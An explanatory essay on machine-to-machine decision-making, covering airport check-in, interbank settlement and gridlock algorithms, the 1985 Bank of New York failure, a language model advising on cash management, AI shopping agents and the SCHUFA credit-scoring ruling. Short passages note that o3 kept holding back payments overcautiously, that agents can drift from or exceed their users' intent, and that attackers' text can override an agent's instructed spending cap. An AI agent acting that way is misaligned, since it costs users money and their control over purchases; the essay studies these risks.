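# Machine-to-machine interaction and the loss of human decision-making

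## What machine-to-machine interaction is, and what is feared from it

Machine-to-machine interaction is exchange between computer systems in which one system's output triggers another's action with no person in between. Banks, airlines, ports, stock exchanges and online shops depend on it. Most of it is routine, as when a program checks another system's records to see whether a payment has cleared, then acts on the result. People worry about it because the process often includes a choice that a clerk, trader or loan officer used to make. A displacement of decisions occurs when such a choice moves from a person to a system, whether the person is gone or stays on only to approve what the system proposes. Saying that a program "decides" means only that its output determines what happens next, and doesn't imply that the program has thoughts or wishes.

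### An airport check-in

In *The second economy*, an essay for the business journal McKinsey Quarterly, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2011) describes an everyday chain of machine-to-machine messages that starts when a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in machine. Once the machine has the name, computers look up the flight and the passenger's travel history, and check the name with the Transportation Security Administration, the US agency that screens air passengers. They also check the seat, frequent-flier status and lounge access. Further messages go to passport control, foreign immigration services and the systems that handle connecting flights. Software adjusts the passenger count and seating to keep the aircraft balanced, according to whether the fuselage is heavier at the front or the back. After three or four seconds, the machine issues a boarding pass, a receipt and a luggage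 tag. The messages continue for some time afterwards, some perhaps to flight controllers. Twenty years earlier, the traveller would have handed a paper ticket to a person at a counter, who would have registered them and taken the luggage.

Arthur describes this from the traveller's side and cites no airline or agency documents, so his account is a sketch of the steps and probably wrong in places. It still shows that most of the messages retrieve facts and only a few decide something, such as whether the passenger may board or which row she sits in. His other example, freight going through Rotterdam, involves more decisions. People with clipboards used to check manifests and telephone ahead to the next destination. Now a portal reads radio tags on the cargo and exchanges data with the shipper, the depots and the destinations, and the systems reroute the cargo if necessary.

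### Arthur's second economy

Arthur argued more broadly that all these exchanges together form a second economy, growing beneath the physical one. He called it "vast, silent, connected, unseen, and autonomous". By autonomous he meant only that people may design it but are not directly involved in running it.

Arthur also offered a rough estimate of its size. US labour productivity had grown by some 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and studies credited digital technology with 65 to 100 percent of that growth. From this he took 2.4 percent a year as the digital contribution. At that rate output doubles in about 30 years, so by 2025 the digital part would be as large as the whole physical economy of 1995. But the ranges he started from allow anything from about 1.6 to 3 percent a year, or a doubling time of 23 to 43 years. Arthur granted that people could dispute the figures but thought this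 missed the point. A bigger limitation for the question of control is that the estimate measures the output economists credit to computers, not the number of decisions computers make. An economy could double its output through faster lookups while people still made every important decision.

He took his definition of "intelligence" from biology, where a thing is intelligent if it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately, as a bacterium does when it swims towards glucose. He ruled out consciousness and wrote that he had no interest in science fiction. He worried about jobs, because most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages, and he expected the second economy to produce plenty while paying fewer people.

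Six years later, Arthur (2017) went further in *Where is technology taking the economy?* The paper opens at Oslo Airport, where he had checked in without meeting an employee and felt oddly "out of human care". He now argued that intelligence, in the biologist's sense, had moved from workers to the exchanges among algorithms. He had visited a Chinese company whose phone app lends money to people while they shop. One set of algorithms recognises the customer's voice, another checks her bank accounts, credit history and social-media profile, and a third weighs the results. The app then offers credit within seconds, so algorithms have taken over an important decision from people.

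Arthur added that such a system needs no central controller. Its order arises from many parts reacting to one another, which is called self-organisation. His example was driverless traffic, in which cars, road markers and signals would adjust to each other with "little or no human awareness or intervention". In 2017 that was still a forecast. The check-in kiosks and the lending app did exist, but designers had laid out which program would query which. Self-organisation is therefore the part of his thesis with the least evidence.

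The sequel ends with questions that Arthur left open: how people will get a share of what the economy produces, where they will find meaning with fewer jobs, what will happen to privacy, and whether people want to depend on systems that anticipate their needs. He was confident that society would adjust over several decades, as Britain did after industrialisation. Neither essay discusses how a person could halt one of these exchanges in the seconds it takes to run, and society's gradual adjustment would not solve that problem.

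### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

That problem is older than the networks. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people may understand what a machine is doing too late to correct it. Wiener (1960) was disputing a common view of the time, that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody put into it, and that a machine must therefore stay open to human correction. He granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build. But machines work faster than people do, so an intelligent criticism of what a machine is doing may arrive long after the machine has finished.

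The argument rests on the feedback loop, a circuit in which a system's output returns to it as input and strengthens or weakens what it does next. A person in charge of a machine closes such a loop by watching what it does and correcting it. Wiener compared an operator without timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. The machine's speed is only one reason an operator may learn too late. In Wiener's example of a bottle factory, the owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere in time had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose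 which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had programmed a computer to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. In an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, barring the odd malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

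Wiener and Samuel were apparently arguing about the same machine, IBM's checkers program. Wiener's best evidence was that the program could beat the man who programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning, and had thereby escaped his "completely effective control". Samuel drew the opposite lesson. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune* magazine, that Samuel had given the program two routines for learning from experience. One stored past positions and how they turned out, and the other improved the way the program appraised a position. Samuel insisted that it won without any knowledge closed to a human player. Memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This is a persuasive case against machine will but a strange answer to Wiener, because he was worried about exactly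 that difference in speed.

Wiener and Samuel were therefore mostly arguing about different things. Wiener's bottle factory has no will and does what its owner asked, and the owner still goes bankrupt even if Samuel is entirely right about where a machine's intentions come from. Samuel also partly concedes Wiener's point with the phrase "subsidiary intentions", since a programmer may write the rules without foreseeing all their consequences.

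Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether human understanding would keep up with machines. Samuel held that people must understand more before they can build a cleverer machine, so their control grows too. Wiener thought that with automatic programming, designers no longer have in mind many of the steps by which the machine reaches its results. Later history seems to fit Wiener's view better. As Arthur noted, engineers had expected to write out rules for recognising faces and voices, but the programs that learned to do so relied on statistical associations in masses of data.

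Samuel (1962) held to his position in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Burck that there was one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but that building it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Two decades later, in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified". He quoted with approval Wiener's own view from the early 1950s that the danger in machines was human stupidity in material form, not an independent will.

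Both men were thinking of a single machine supervised by an owner or programmer. Samuel's reply is harder to apply when several firms' programs react to one another, because the programmers' intentions may conflict and the joint result may match none of them.

### Three claims that are often run together

*Human-machine social systems*, a research review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), stresses that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce outcomes nobody intended, provided there are many of them and they depend on one another. This is usually called emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that no member was designed to produce alone. It is not always harmful. Trading programs, each built to profit its owner, can make a market more liquid and its prices more accurate. Emergent behaviour also need not involve a purpose, a point that much writing on the subject gets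 wrong.

People mix up three claims about machine-to-machine interaction. The first, displacement, is that machines now make decisions that people used to make. The second is that people have lost human oversight, which is the practical ability to see and understand what a system does and to stop or reverse it. The third is that the network pursues aims of its own. An aim here means an outcome that the network as a whole keeps steering towards when conditions change, beyond what anyone told its parts to do.

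The Union of International Associations keeps an online encyclopedia of world problems. Its entry *Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence* says that machines may become as intelligent as humans. The next sentence concludes that they will take over and destroy or enslave humanity, without first explaining why they would try.

Burck, writing in 1964, was more careful to separate the fear of lost jobs, the fear that machines would outclass people, and the fear that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. On the last, he cited David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally making the judgments to make them. This warning is about oversight and would hold even for a machine with no will of its own. Burck objected that such warnings came from supposition rather than experience,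 and that a company which left its judgment to a computer would lose to smarter competitors. The first objection was fair at the time, but experience came later, for instance with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The second assumes that careful human judgment wins in competition, which may well be false where the fastest response takes the profit.

A record showing that software allots every seat on every flight would be excellent evidence of displacement, but it would look the same whether or not the booking systems had a joint aim. Displacement is at most a precondition, since a network whose parts decide nothing cannot pursue an aim, and the kiosks at Oslo already meet it. To find evidence of an aim, someone would have to block the outcome, see whether the network reached it by a different route, and then rule out that a person had instructed any part of it to do so.

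Machines can escape human oversight without having a goal of their own. A bottle factory can run beyond its owner's control while still pursuing the goal he gave it. Conversely, a network might have its own goal and still stop when a technician unplugs it. Emergent behaviour does not establish a goal either. A traffic jam forms without a plan as drivers react to one another, but if the police clear it, nothing in the jam works to re-form it elsewhere. Feedback loops make goals harder to identify, because a loop that holds some quantity steady can look from outside as if it is pursuing a goal, and theories of group agency disagree about when it is.

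A network with no purpose of its own can also cause harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, treats harm from technology for which no single institution is primarily responsible as a separate type, and sorts the other types by what the creators intended. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) notes that in 1968 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how individuals in a world of computers could keep their "freedom from the control of anonymous powers", which can include powers that nobody in particular holds.

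### Four questions for each case

The systems that supply evidence on these claims differ a good deal. Some follow fixed rules, as bank payment software does. Others are AI agents, programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, towards a goal someone gave them. The model inside is usually a language model, an AI model trained on text that produces text. The agents at OpenAI that built themselves a message board in July 2026 were of this sort. Four questions make such different cases comparable:

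1. Who decided before, and who decides now?
2. What passes between the machines?
3. Did joint behaviour arise that nobody designed?
4. Could people see what was happening and stop it in time?

Asking who made a decision before the machines did avoids counting a choice as taken from people when no person ever made it. Nobody at the old airline counter recalculated the aircraft's balance with each boarding pass, so some of what the software does there may be new work. What the machines send each other limits what they can do jointly. A program that receives only a price has less to react to than one that receives a page of text. To show that joint behaviour was not designed, an investigator has to compare what each program was built to do with what the group did. A surprising result is not enough, since one badly written program can produce one on its own.

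Whether people can stop an automated process in time depends on how quickly it does harm and how long they need to notice and act. Where the harm is quicker, people sometimes install a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the process when some measured quantity passes a limit. This is a partial answer to Wiener, because people make the judgment before the event, when they have time for it. But the breaker covers only the dangers that someone thought to measure.

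For the airport check-in, the answers are mostly unalarming. A chain of systems now registers the passenger, a job a clerk used to do. The systems exchange names, statuses and seat numbers, and nothing in Arthur's account went beyond what the designers wanted. The traveller sees a pause of three or four seconds. On the last question, Arthur does not say whether anyone at the airline could have found out in that time why a system had refused her.

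## Bank payments started and settled by software

A payment between banks passes through several decisions, and the last is hard to undo. If a company in Copenhagen tells its bank to pay 100 million kroner to a supplier with an account at another bank, nobody at either bank normally needs to look at the payment. Software handles it from order to final transfer, mostly by following rules that people wrote in advance.

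### One payment from order to settlement

The bank's software first verifies that the order comes from the company by checking passwords, codes and signatures under a security procedure that bank and customer agreed on. It also confirms that the account holds enough money. A person at the company decided to pay, but a fixed rule determines whether the bank accepts the order as hers. According to an alert on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, a business payment order in the United States generally binds the customer even if nobody at the company authorised it, provided the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith.

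The bank then checks the payment for fraud, typically with a model trained on past payments. The model estimates the likelihood of fraud from details such as the amount, the payee and the time of day. Payments that score below the bank's threshold go straight through, and the software holds the others until an employee reviews them. Employees therefore still decide on the payments the model flags, but they don't see the fraudulent ones it misses.

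The payment may then have to wait. Large payments between banks usually go through a real-time gross settlement system, which moves each payment individually between the banks' accounts at the central bank. At each bank, a cash manager decides how much money to put in that account in the morning and how fast to release payments during the day. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (an institution that serves central banks), Aldasoro and Desai (2025) note that the simple decisions, particularly on small payments that are not urgent, are already automated with predefined rules, while people still make the harder ones.

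The system makes the final transfer by rule alone. If the sending bank's balance covers the payment, the system irrevocably debits one account and credits the other. Otherwise the payment joins a queue. At this stage the banks' computers exchange essentially only an amount, a sender, a receiver and a place in the queue, but that is enough to cause a jam that no bank intended.

### How settlement software clears a jam

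Banks used to send each other payments all day and settle only the differences in the evening. This practice, called netting, needs little money, but if one bank fails before evening, it can cause others to fail. Gross settlement, in which each payment is settled individually and immediately, removes that danger but requires far more liquidity, or money available for settlement. Bech and Soramäki (2001), in *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems*, measured the difference using real Danish payments. Settling everything at the end of the day required liquidity worth 10.7 percent of the day's payments on average, while settling everything immediately required 37.2 percent. Liquidity costs money because central banks usually lend it only for a fee or against collateral. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for incoming payments before sending its own, and if enough banks wait,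 payments stall.

Take three banks, A, B and C, with 10 each in their accounts. A owes B 100, B owes C 95, and C owes A 92. None of them can pay first. If the system settles all three payments at the same instant, however, no balance falls below zero:

| Bank | Holds | Sends | Receives | Change | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 92 | −8 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 95 | 100 | +5 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 92 | 95 | +3 | 13 |

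Bech and Soramäki call this a gridlock, because the payments are stuck only as long as the system settles them one at a time. In a deadlock, there is too little money even to settle them simultaneously. If A had held 5 instead of 10, simultaneous settlement would have left it at −3, and the payments would have stayed in the queue until A obtained another 3.

The general condition is short. For a set X of queued payments to settle together, each bank *i* must satisfy B<sub>i</sub> − S<sub>i</sub>(X) + R<sub>i</sub>(X) ≥ 0. Here B<sub>i</sub> is its present balance, including any credit line, S<sub>i</sub>(X) is what it sends within the set, and R<sub>i</sub>(X) is what it receives. The task is to find the largest set that meets the condition while keeping each bank's payments in the order the bank chose. The Danish central bank and the Technical University of Denmark developed an algorithm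 that does this in three steps:

1. Put every queued payment into the set.
2. Work out what each bank's balance would be if the whole set settled. If none is negative, stop and settle the set.
3. Otherwise pick any bank with a negative balance, remove the last payment in its queue from the set, and go back to step 2.

In the example above, the algorithm stops immediately. If A also owed C a payment of 5, queued behind the 100 to B, A would end at −3, so the software would drop the 5 and settle the other three payments. If A had instead put the 5 first, it would have settled on its own, because A can afford it. A would then have had 5 left, too little for the other three payments to settle together, and these payments, worth 287, would have had to wait.

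A central bank that could reorder the queue would avoid this. Bech and Soramäki give two reasons for leaving the order alone. Many banks do not want a third party to control it, and the central bank does not want legal trouble if an urgent payment goes out late. Keeping the order fixed also makes the calculation much easier. If the algorithm could choose freely among 30 payments, there would be over a billion possible sets, and no known method is sure to find the best one quickly. Under a fixed order it removes at most 30 payments and always finds the best permitted solution, whichever overdrawn bank it starts with.

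The two economists tested the algorithm on 64 days of Danish payments and 100 days of Finnish ones. When liquidity was scarce, it cut delay by up to half on the Danish data but only by about 10 percent on the Finnish data, partly because many of the Finnish banks' payments were to or from other countries and didn't go through the queue. Without the algorithm, the Danish system spent 62 percent of an average day in gridlock at the lowest level of liquidity they tested.

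Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, put the algorithm into KRONOS, the settlement system it opened on 19 November 2001. Bech and Soramäki (2001) described it in *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems*, published in the bank's quarterly review. They conceded that gridlock was not then a major problem, since close to 80 percent of payments in the old system settled by noon, but they expected the algorithm to matter on crisis days. The algorithm probably did not take a decision away from anyone either. A cash manager sees only her own bank's queue, so she could not have found the largest set of payments that could settle together, however much time she had. She did decide which of her bank's payments went first, and that decision stayed with the bank.

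The simulations' weak point is that the banks in them never react. A bank that knows software will clear payment jams can economise on liquidity, and Canadian banks apparently do. In *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Garratt, Lu and Tian found from detailed data on the country's new large-value payment system that participants exploit its jam-clearing arrangement to save liquidity. The pattern fits the equilibrium of what they call a "gridlock game". The arrangement for clearing jams therefore gives banks a reason to create them. This joint behaviour goes beyond the software's purpose, but the money each bank saves is enough to explain it, without supposing that the network has an aim of its own.

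### The Bank of New York failure of 1985

Unlike a jam, which leaves the money where it was, a software fault at one bank on 21 November 1985 drained tens of billions of dollars from its account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Ennis and Price (2015) reconstruct the day from testimony and newspaper reports in *Discount Window Lending*, a paper named after the Federal Reserve's facility for lending to banks.

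The Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government securities for the big Wall Street brokers. It received securities from sellers and passed them on to buyers over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. Whenever securities reached the bank, Fedwire took the payment for them out of the bank's account, and when the bank passed them on, Fedwire put the buyer's payment in. Short overdrafts during the day were normal.

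On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record volume. Its recently installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, and the failure damaged the database of accounts and trades. The bank could no longer tell the Federal Reserve where to send the securities it was receiving, so its outgoing deliveries stopped. All through Thursday, however, Fedwire went on bringing in securities and charging the bank for them, as it was designed to do.

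It took people most of the day to work out what was wrong. Early that morning the bank told the New York Fed, the regional arm of the Federal Reserve, that it was still finishing Wednesday's work, which sounded routine. The New York Fed heard of a software problem at around 11:30 and learned only in the afternoon that the bank could not redeliver. The overdraft exceeded $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. Officials kept Fedwire open into the night so that the bank could borrow in the market and deliver whatever it managed to process. At 2:15 a.m. the New York Fed lent it $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets, with customers' Treasury securities and the bank's own assets as collateral. Because the bank had miscalculated its position, a further $1 billion remained overdrawn.

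Wiener's warning about knowledge that arrives too late fits Thursday better than Friday. By 11 a.m. on Friday the bank had run up another $2 billion, and this time the New York Fed knew why. It was able to intervene by refusing to accept securities for the bank for about an hour and a half, but its president, E. Gerald Corrigan, later testified that this left some other firms less willing and able to transfer securities among themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’* reported that the bank repaired its computers later that day and repaid the loan with $5 million in interest.

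Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the loan before a congressional subcommittee that December. Volcker (1985) argued that without it, other firms would have run short of cash and other banks would have gone into overdraft. He said no mechanical system could be both "fail-safe" and commercially viable. Ennis and Price worry that if banks and brokers expect the central bank to step in, they will have less reason to pay for backup systems and testing, a problem economists call moral hazard. The loan even carried a lower rate than banks were charging one another that day, although the Bank of New York had to finance some $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them. The following May, the Federal Reserve issued its *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) for loans that arise from computer breakdowns.

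Ennis and Price also doubt that the wider market needed protecting, because everyone who used the clearing banks had a contract with them and could have bargained over the risk. This is a reasonable point about what firms should do beforehand, but it would have been little help to Corrigan on the night, when refusing to lend would have risked the chain of overdrafts that Volcker described.

### A language model as cash manager

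The 1985 software kept records and passed on instructions. Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a language model could also make some of the cash manager's judgments. They used o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, without special training in banking. In each test, which involved no real money, they gave the model a written description of a bank's available money, the payments waiting and the chance of more coming in or going out, then asked it what to do.

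In the simplest test, the model had $10 to spend and two $1 payments in the queue, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. Sending even one of the small payments would leave $9, too little to cover the urgent one. The model held both back. In a later test, where incoming money was likely, it released the less risky payments and withheld others. When asked how much liquidity to set aside at the start of a day, it recommended a modest sum if large receipts were probable, trading a small risk of running short for lower costs. ChatGPT's agent mode also completed an online questionnaire of such tasks by itself and referred abnormal-looking instructions to a person.

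In *From prompts to payments*, Aldasoro and Desai report that the model kept delaying the small payments even when they greatly lowered the odds of the urgent one. They count this as robustness. It may also be a weakness, because at some point the urgent payment becomes too unlikely to justify delaying two real ones, and a habit of caution would produce the same results in these tests as careful calculation. The model's choices also began to vary somewhat between runs as they added contingencies, which they compare to the discretion of human managers. But a bank has to explain late payments to customers and supervisors, and a fixed rule is at least consistent.

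The experiment covers only the second of the working paper's five levels of autonomy, in which the model recommends an action and a person carries it out. The journal version of *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* also makes more cautious claims than the working paper. The working paper found that the model "closely replicates" prudent practice and suggested that routine tasks could be automated. The journal version describes the recommendations as "broadly consistent" with such practice and says that general-purpose models "may assist" with routine decisions.

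A larger gap is that the model managed one bank's money while no other bank responded. Holding payments back is prudent for one bank but expensive for the others, which are waiting for that money. If many banks used the same model and all held back payments on its advice at once, they would create the gridlock that Bech and Soramäki described. No algorithm could clear it if the banks were really short of money. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that relying on similar models could make banks behave alike, and they recommend simulations with several agents before anyone deploys such tools across a system.

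### When an AI agent starts the payment

In all these cases a person or a company had ordered the payment. AI agents now take over part of that step. The card network Visa distinguishes assisted commerce, in which software recommends a purchase and the customer gives final approval, from autonomous payments, in which the agent completes the purchase on its own. Visa says that assisted commerce has arrived and expects full autonomy to take longer. But Beery's *AI agents and security*, also for Visa, describes pilots in which agents already ran whole payment flows within preset limits. It is unclear how common this is. In The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 58 percent of merchants reported purchases by agents on their platforms, but they had few agreed ways of detecting an agent.

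Payment companies and AI developers have written shared technical rules, called protocols, to make such purchases work between firms. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025), a year-end review by a payments news site, describes one from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets agents find products, authenticate the user and start a payment over existing networks. Another, AP2, is an open standard meant to let any compliant agent deal with any compliant merchant. Several approaches rely on a mandate, a digital instruction that the customer signs with a cryptographic key, such as an order for running shoes at no more than $120. Anyone who handles the payment can then check what the customer agreed to and whether somebody has altered it.

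A signature does not guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, however. *AgentBank* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, points out that an attacker can manipulate an agent through text it reads or stores, and that the agent can then spend everything in its wallet unless something beneath the model enforces a limit. An attacker's text can override a spending cap written into the agent's instructions, but not one enforced by the wallet's or bank's software.

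Mandates also do little to show that the seller is honest. The payments magazine The Green Sheet reports that a scam-detection service found fraudulent sites imitating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. An agent could pay such a site while fully complying with its mandate.

The card networks have added obligations for the companies that run agents. According to Mondaq, Visa requires these companies to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that the records matter because, once software can start a payment, market participants need to know who authorised it, what mandate applied and whether the seller delivered, and someone must be able to reconstruct this afterwards.

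If the agent exceeds its instructions, who bears the loss depends in the United States on how it paid. Mondaq's reading of the law is unfavourable to users:

- For transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E applies. If the consumer gave an agent her login details, the law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even one outside the scope she intended.
- For credit cards, Regulation Z asks whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which is a broad test. But the consumer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then takes the loss.
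- For business payment orders and all wire transfers, the agreed security procedure usually decides the matter, and the customer is bound if the bank followed it.

None of this settles what the company behind the agent owes its user. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, which is too short for the passenger to clear customs and check her bags in again. The agent followed her instructions, which didn't say that the ticket had to be usable. The outcome of a dispute would depend on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

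In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann, the technology chief of a firm that handles payment disputes, calls the wider problem "intent drift". An agent can stay within its permissions and still buy something its user does not want. Kossmann's firm earns money from disputes, but Mastercard, which would rather have fewer of them, also notes that a payment may be technically authorised while it remains uncertain whether the agent's action still reflects what the user intended. Samuel would probably have called the agent's aims "subsidiary intentions", although here no programmer specified the rules for deriving them.

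### The banks' principles and their limits on agents

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint paper, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. "Consumers are unclear if AI agents will act in their interests," they wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks expected more fraud, scams and disputes, and found the current division of liability unclear and inefficient.

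The fullest account, InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), lists five principles proposed by six banks: transparency, security, privacy and data, freedom of choice, and interoperability. The banks included transparency because an agent may favour products that earn its provider a higher commission, or that the provider can process at lower cost, over better value. They also proposed that losses should fall where the risks and errors arise, with auditable records of the customer's instructions used to determine liability. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) adds that the banks planned to discuss proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose when an agent takes part in a sale. According to Finance.ua, they also intend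 to write a second paper on putting the principles into practice.

Within a month several large US banks had stopped waiting for standards. The immediate trigger seems to have been Muse, a personal AI assistant that Meta launched in September. Customers could hand it their bank passwords, and Finance.ua reports that Meta had to repair a critical flaw which might have let an attacker take over the assistant and its permissions. The banks' measures, as set out in the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), differ in how much they forbid:

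| Bank | Measure |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced on 13 October that outside agents may not act in customer accounts. Under terms for January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. |
| Bank of America | Said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. |
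| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money. It is developing connections through which agents can only read information. |
| Citigroup | Said on 16 October that outside agents may not log in or make transactions. |
| Wells Fargo | Did not block agents. Under terms for 24 November, customers use them at their own risk, and every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised. |

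Most of these banks still let approved services read account data, so software can inform the decision to move money, but a person has to make it. Wells Fargo does nearly the opposite, allowing the agent but making the customer bear the loss. JPMorgan Chase uses both approaches.

Banks have good technical reasons for the blocks. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's systems cannot distinguish it from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, and its actions leave no separate trail, which makes it hard to see what it did or to stop it without locking out the customer as well. There is much less evidence of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* found that the reports of late October did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents, although a source familiar with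 the bank said it had seen no rogue ones in its systems. The number of attempts at Schwab is uncertain too. The National Law Review puts it at 10 to 20 a week, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* puts it at dozens.

The banks also have a commercial motive to block the agents. US checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent on average, and an agent could sweep a household's idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 percent. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates, according to The Paypers, that paying 3 percent on deposits that now earn no interest would cost JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan Chase is building its own cash-sweeping tool, according to PYMNTS. The security argument could still be right, but a bank with this much at stake would probably have looked for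 reasons to block the agents anyway.

Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reported that by November JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank were warning customers they might have to pay for an AI agent's errors. Such warnings do not automatically override federal consumer law. Mondaq considers liability between customer and bank largely settled in the bank's favour, but US officials cited by The Paypers think the law on authorising autonomous software may need clarifying.

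### Speed and cost against the risks

For a household with $10,000 in a checking account, the sweep would raise yearly interest from about $10 to between $330 and $500. Banks count this same money as a loss, so a large part of the "risk" is a transfer from banks to their customers. Two concerns remain. Banks fund their lending with these low-interest deposits, as Apollo's economist warns, and agents could withdraw them quickly. Depositors have always been free to leave, but they move slowly and at different times. Many agents watching the same interest rates could move deposits on the same afternoon, though nobody has yet seen this happen to a large bank.

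*AgentBank* calculates that pooling the money behind many agents, instead of filling a separate wallet for each, would cut idle balances by 52 to 77 percent. Netting offered banks the same saving. Pooling also has the same drawback, because those who share a reserve can exhaust it if they all need it at once. The paper therefore models both the savings and how fast automated depositors would drain the reserves. In each of these systems, from KRONOS to the agent's wallet, somebody can pay for spare money or accept some delay, and software eases that trade-off but doesn't remove it.

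Bank of America accepts some delay by having a person approve every outgoing payment. Because a settled payment is final, this is the last point at which human oversight can prevent a loss. The approval step also gives up much of the speed that makes an agent attractive, and it will offer little protection if customers learn to tap "approve" without reading. For now, many customers seem to want the delay. PYMNTS found that half of Americans had made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24 percent of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

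## Credit scores that decide loans

A customer can approve a payment that an AI agent prepares for her, but a loan needs approval from an employee of the lender. The applicant usually learns only the result, which often depends on a credit score that estimates how likely she is to repay. If one company's program computes the score and another company refuses the loan because of it, the applicant may struggle to find out which company decided.

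### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with credit scores. Its program groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts her behavior from theirs. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The lender took no part in the court case, so its account of the refusal is missing.

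In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the court that interprets EU law for national courts, whether computing a score can itself count as an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that it can.

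### What Article 22 forbids

The answer matters because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
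- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

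Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The judges thought this broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. To assess the effect on the person, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

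The judges wanted to close a gap in applicants' protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant none of the explanations that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might owe them but could not give them, because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. The lender could also have an employee sign each refusal and argue that its decision was no longer solely automated. An applicant refused because of an automated score could then have no right to an explanation from either company.

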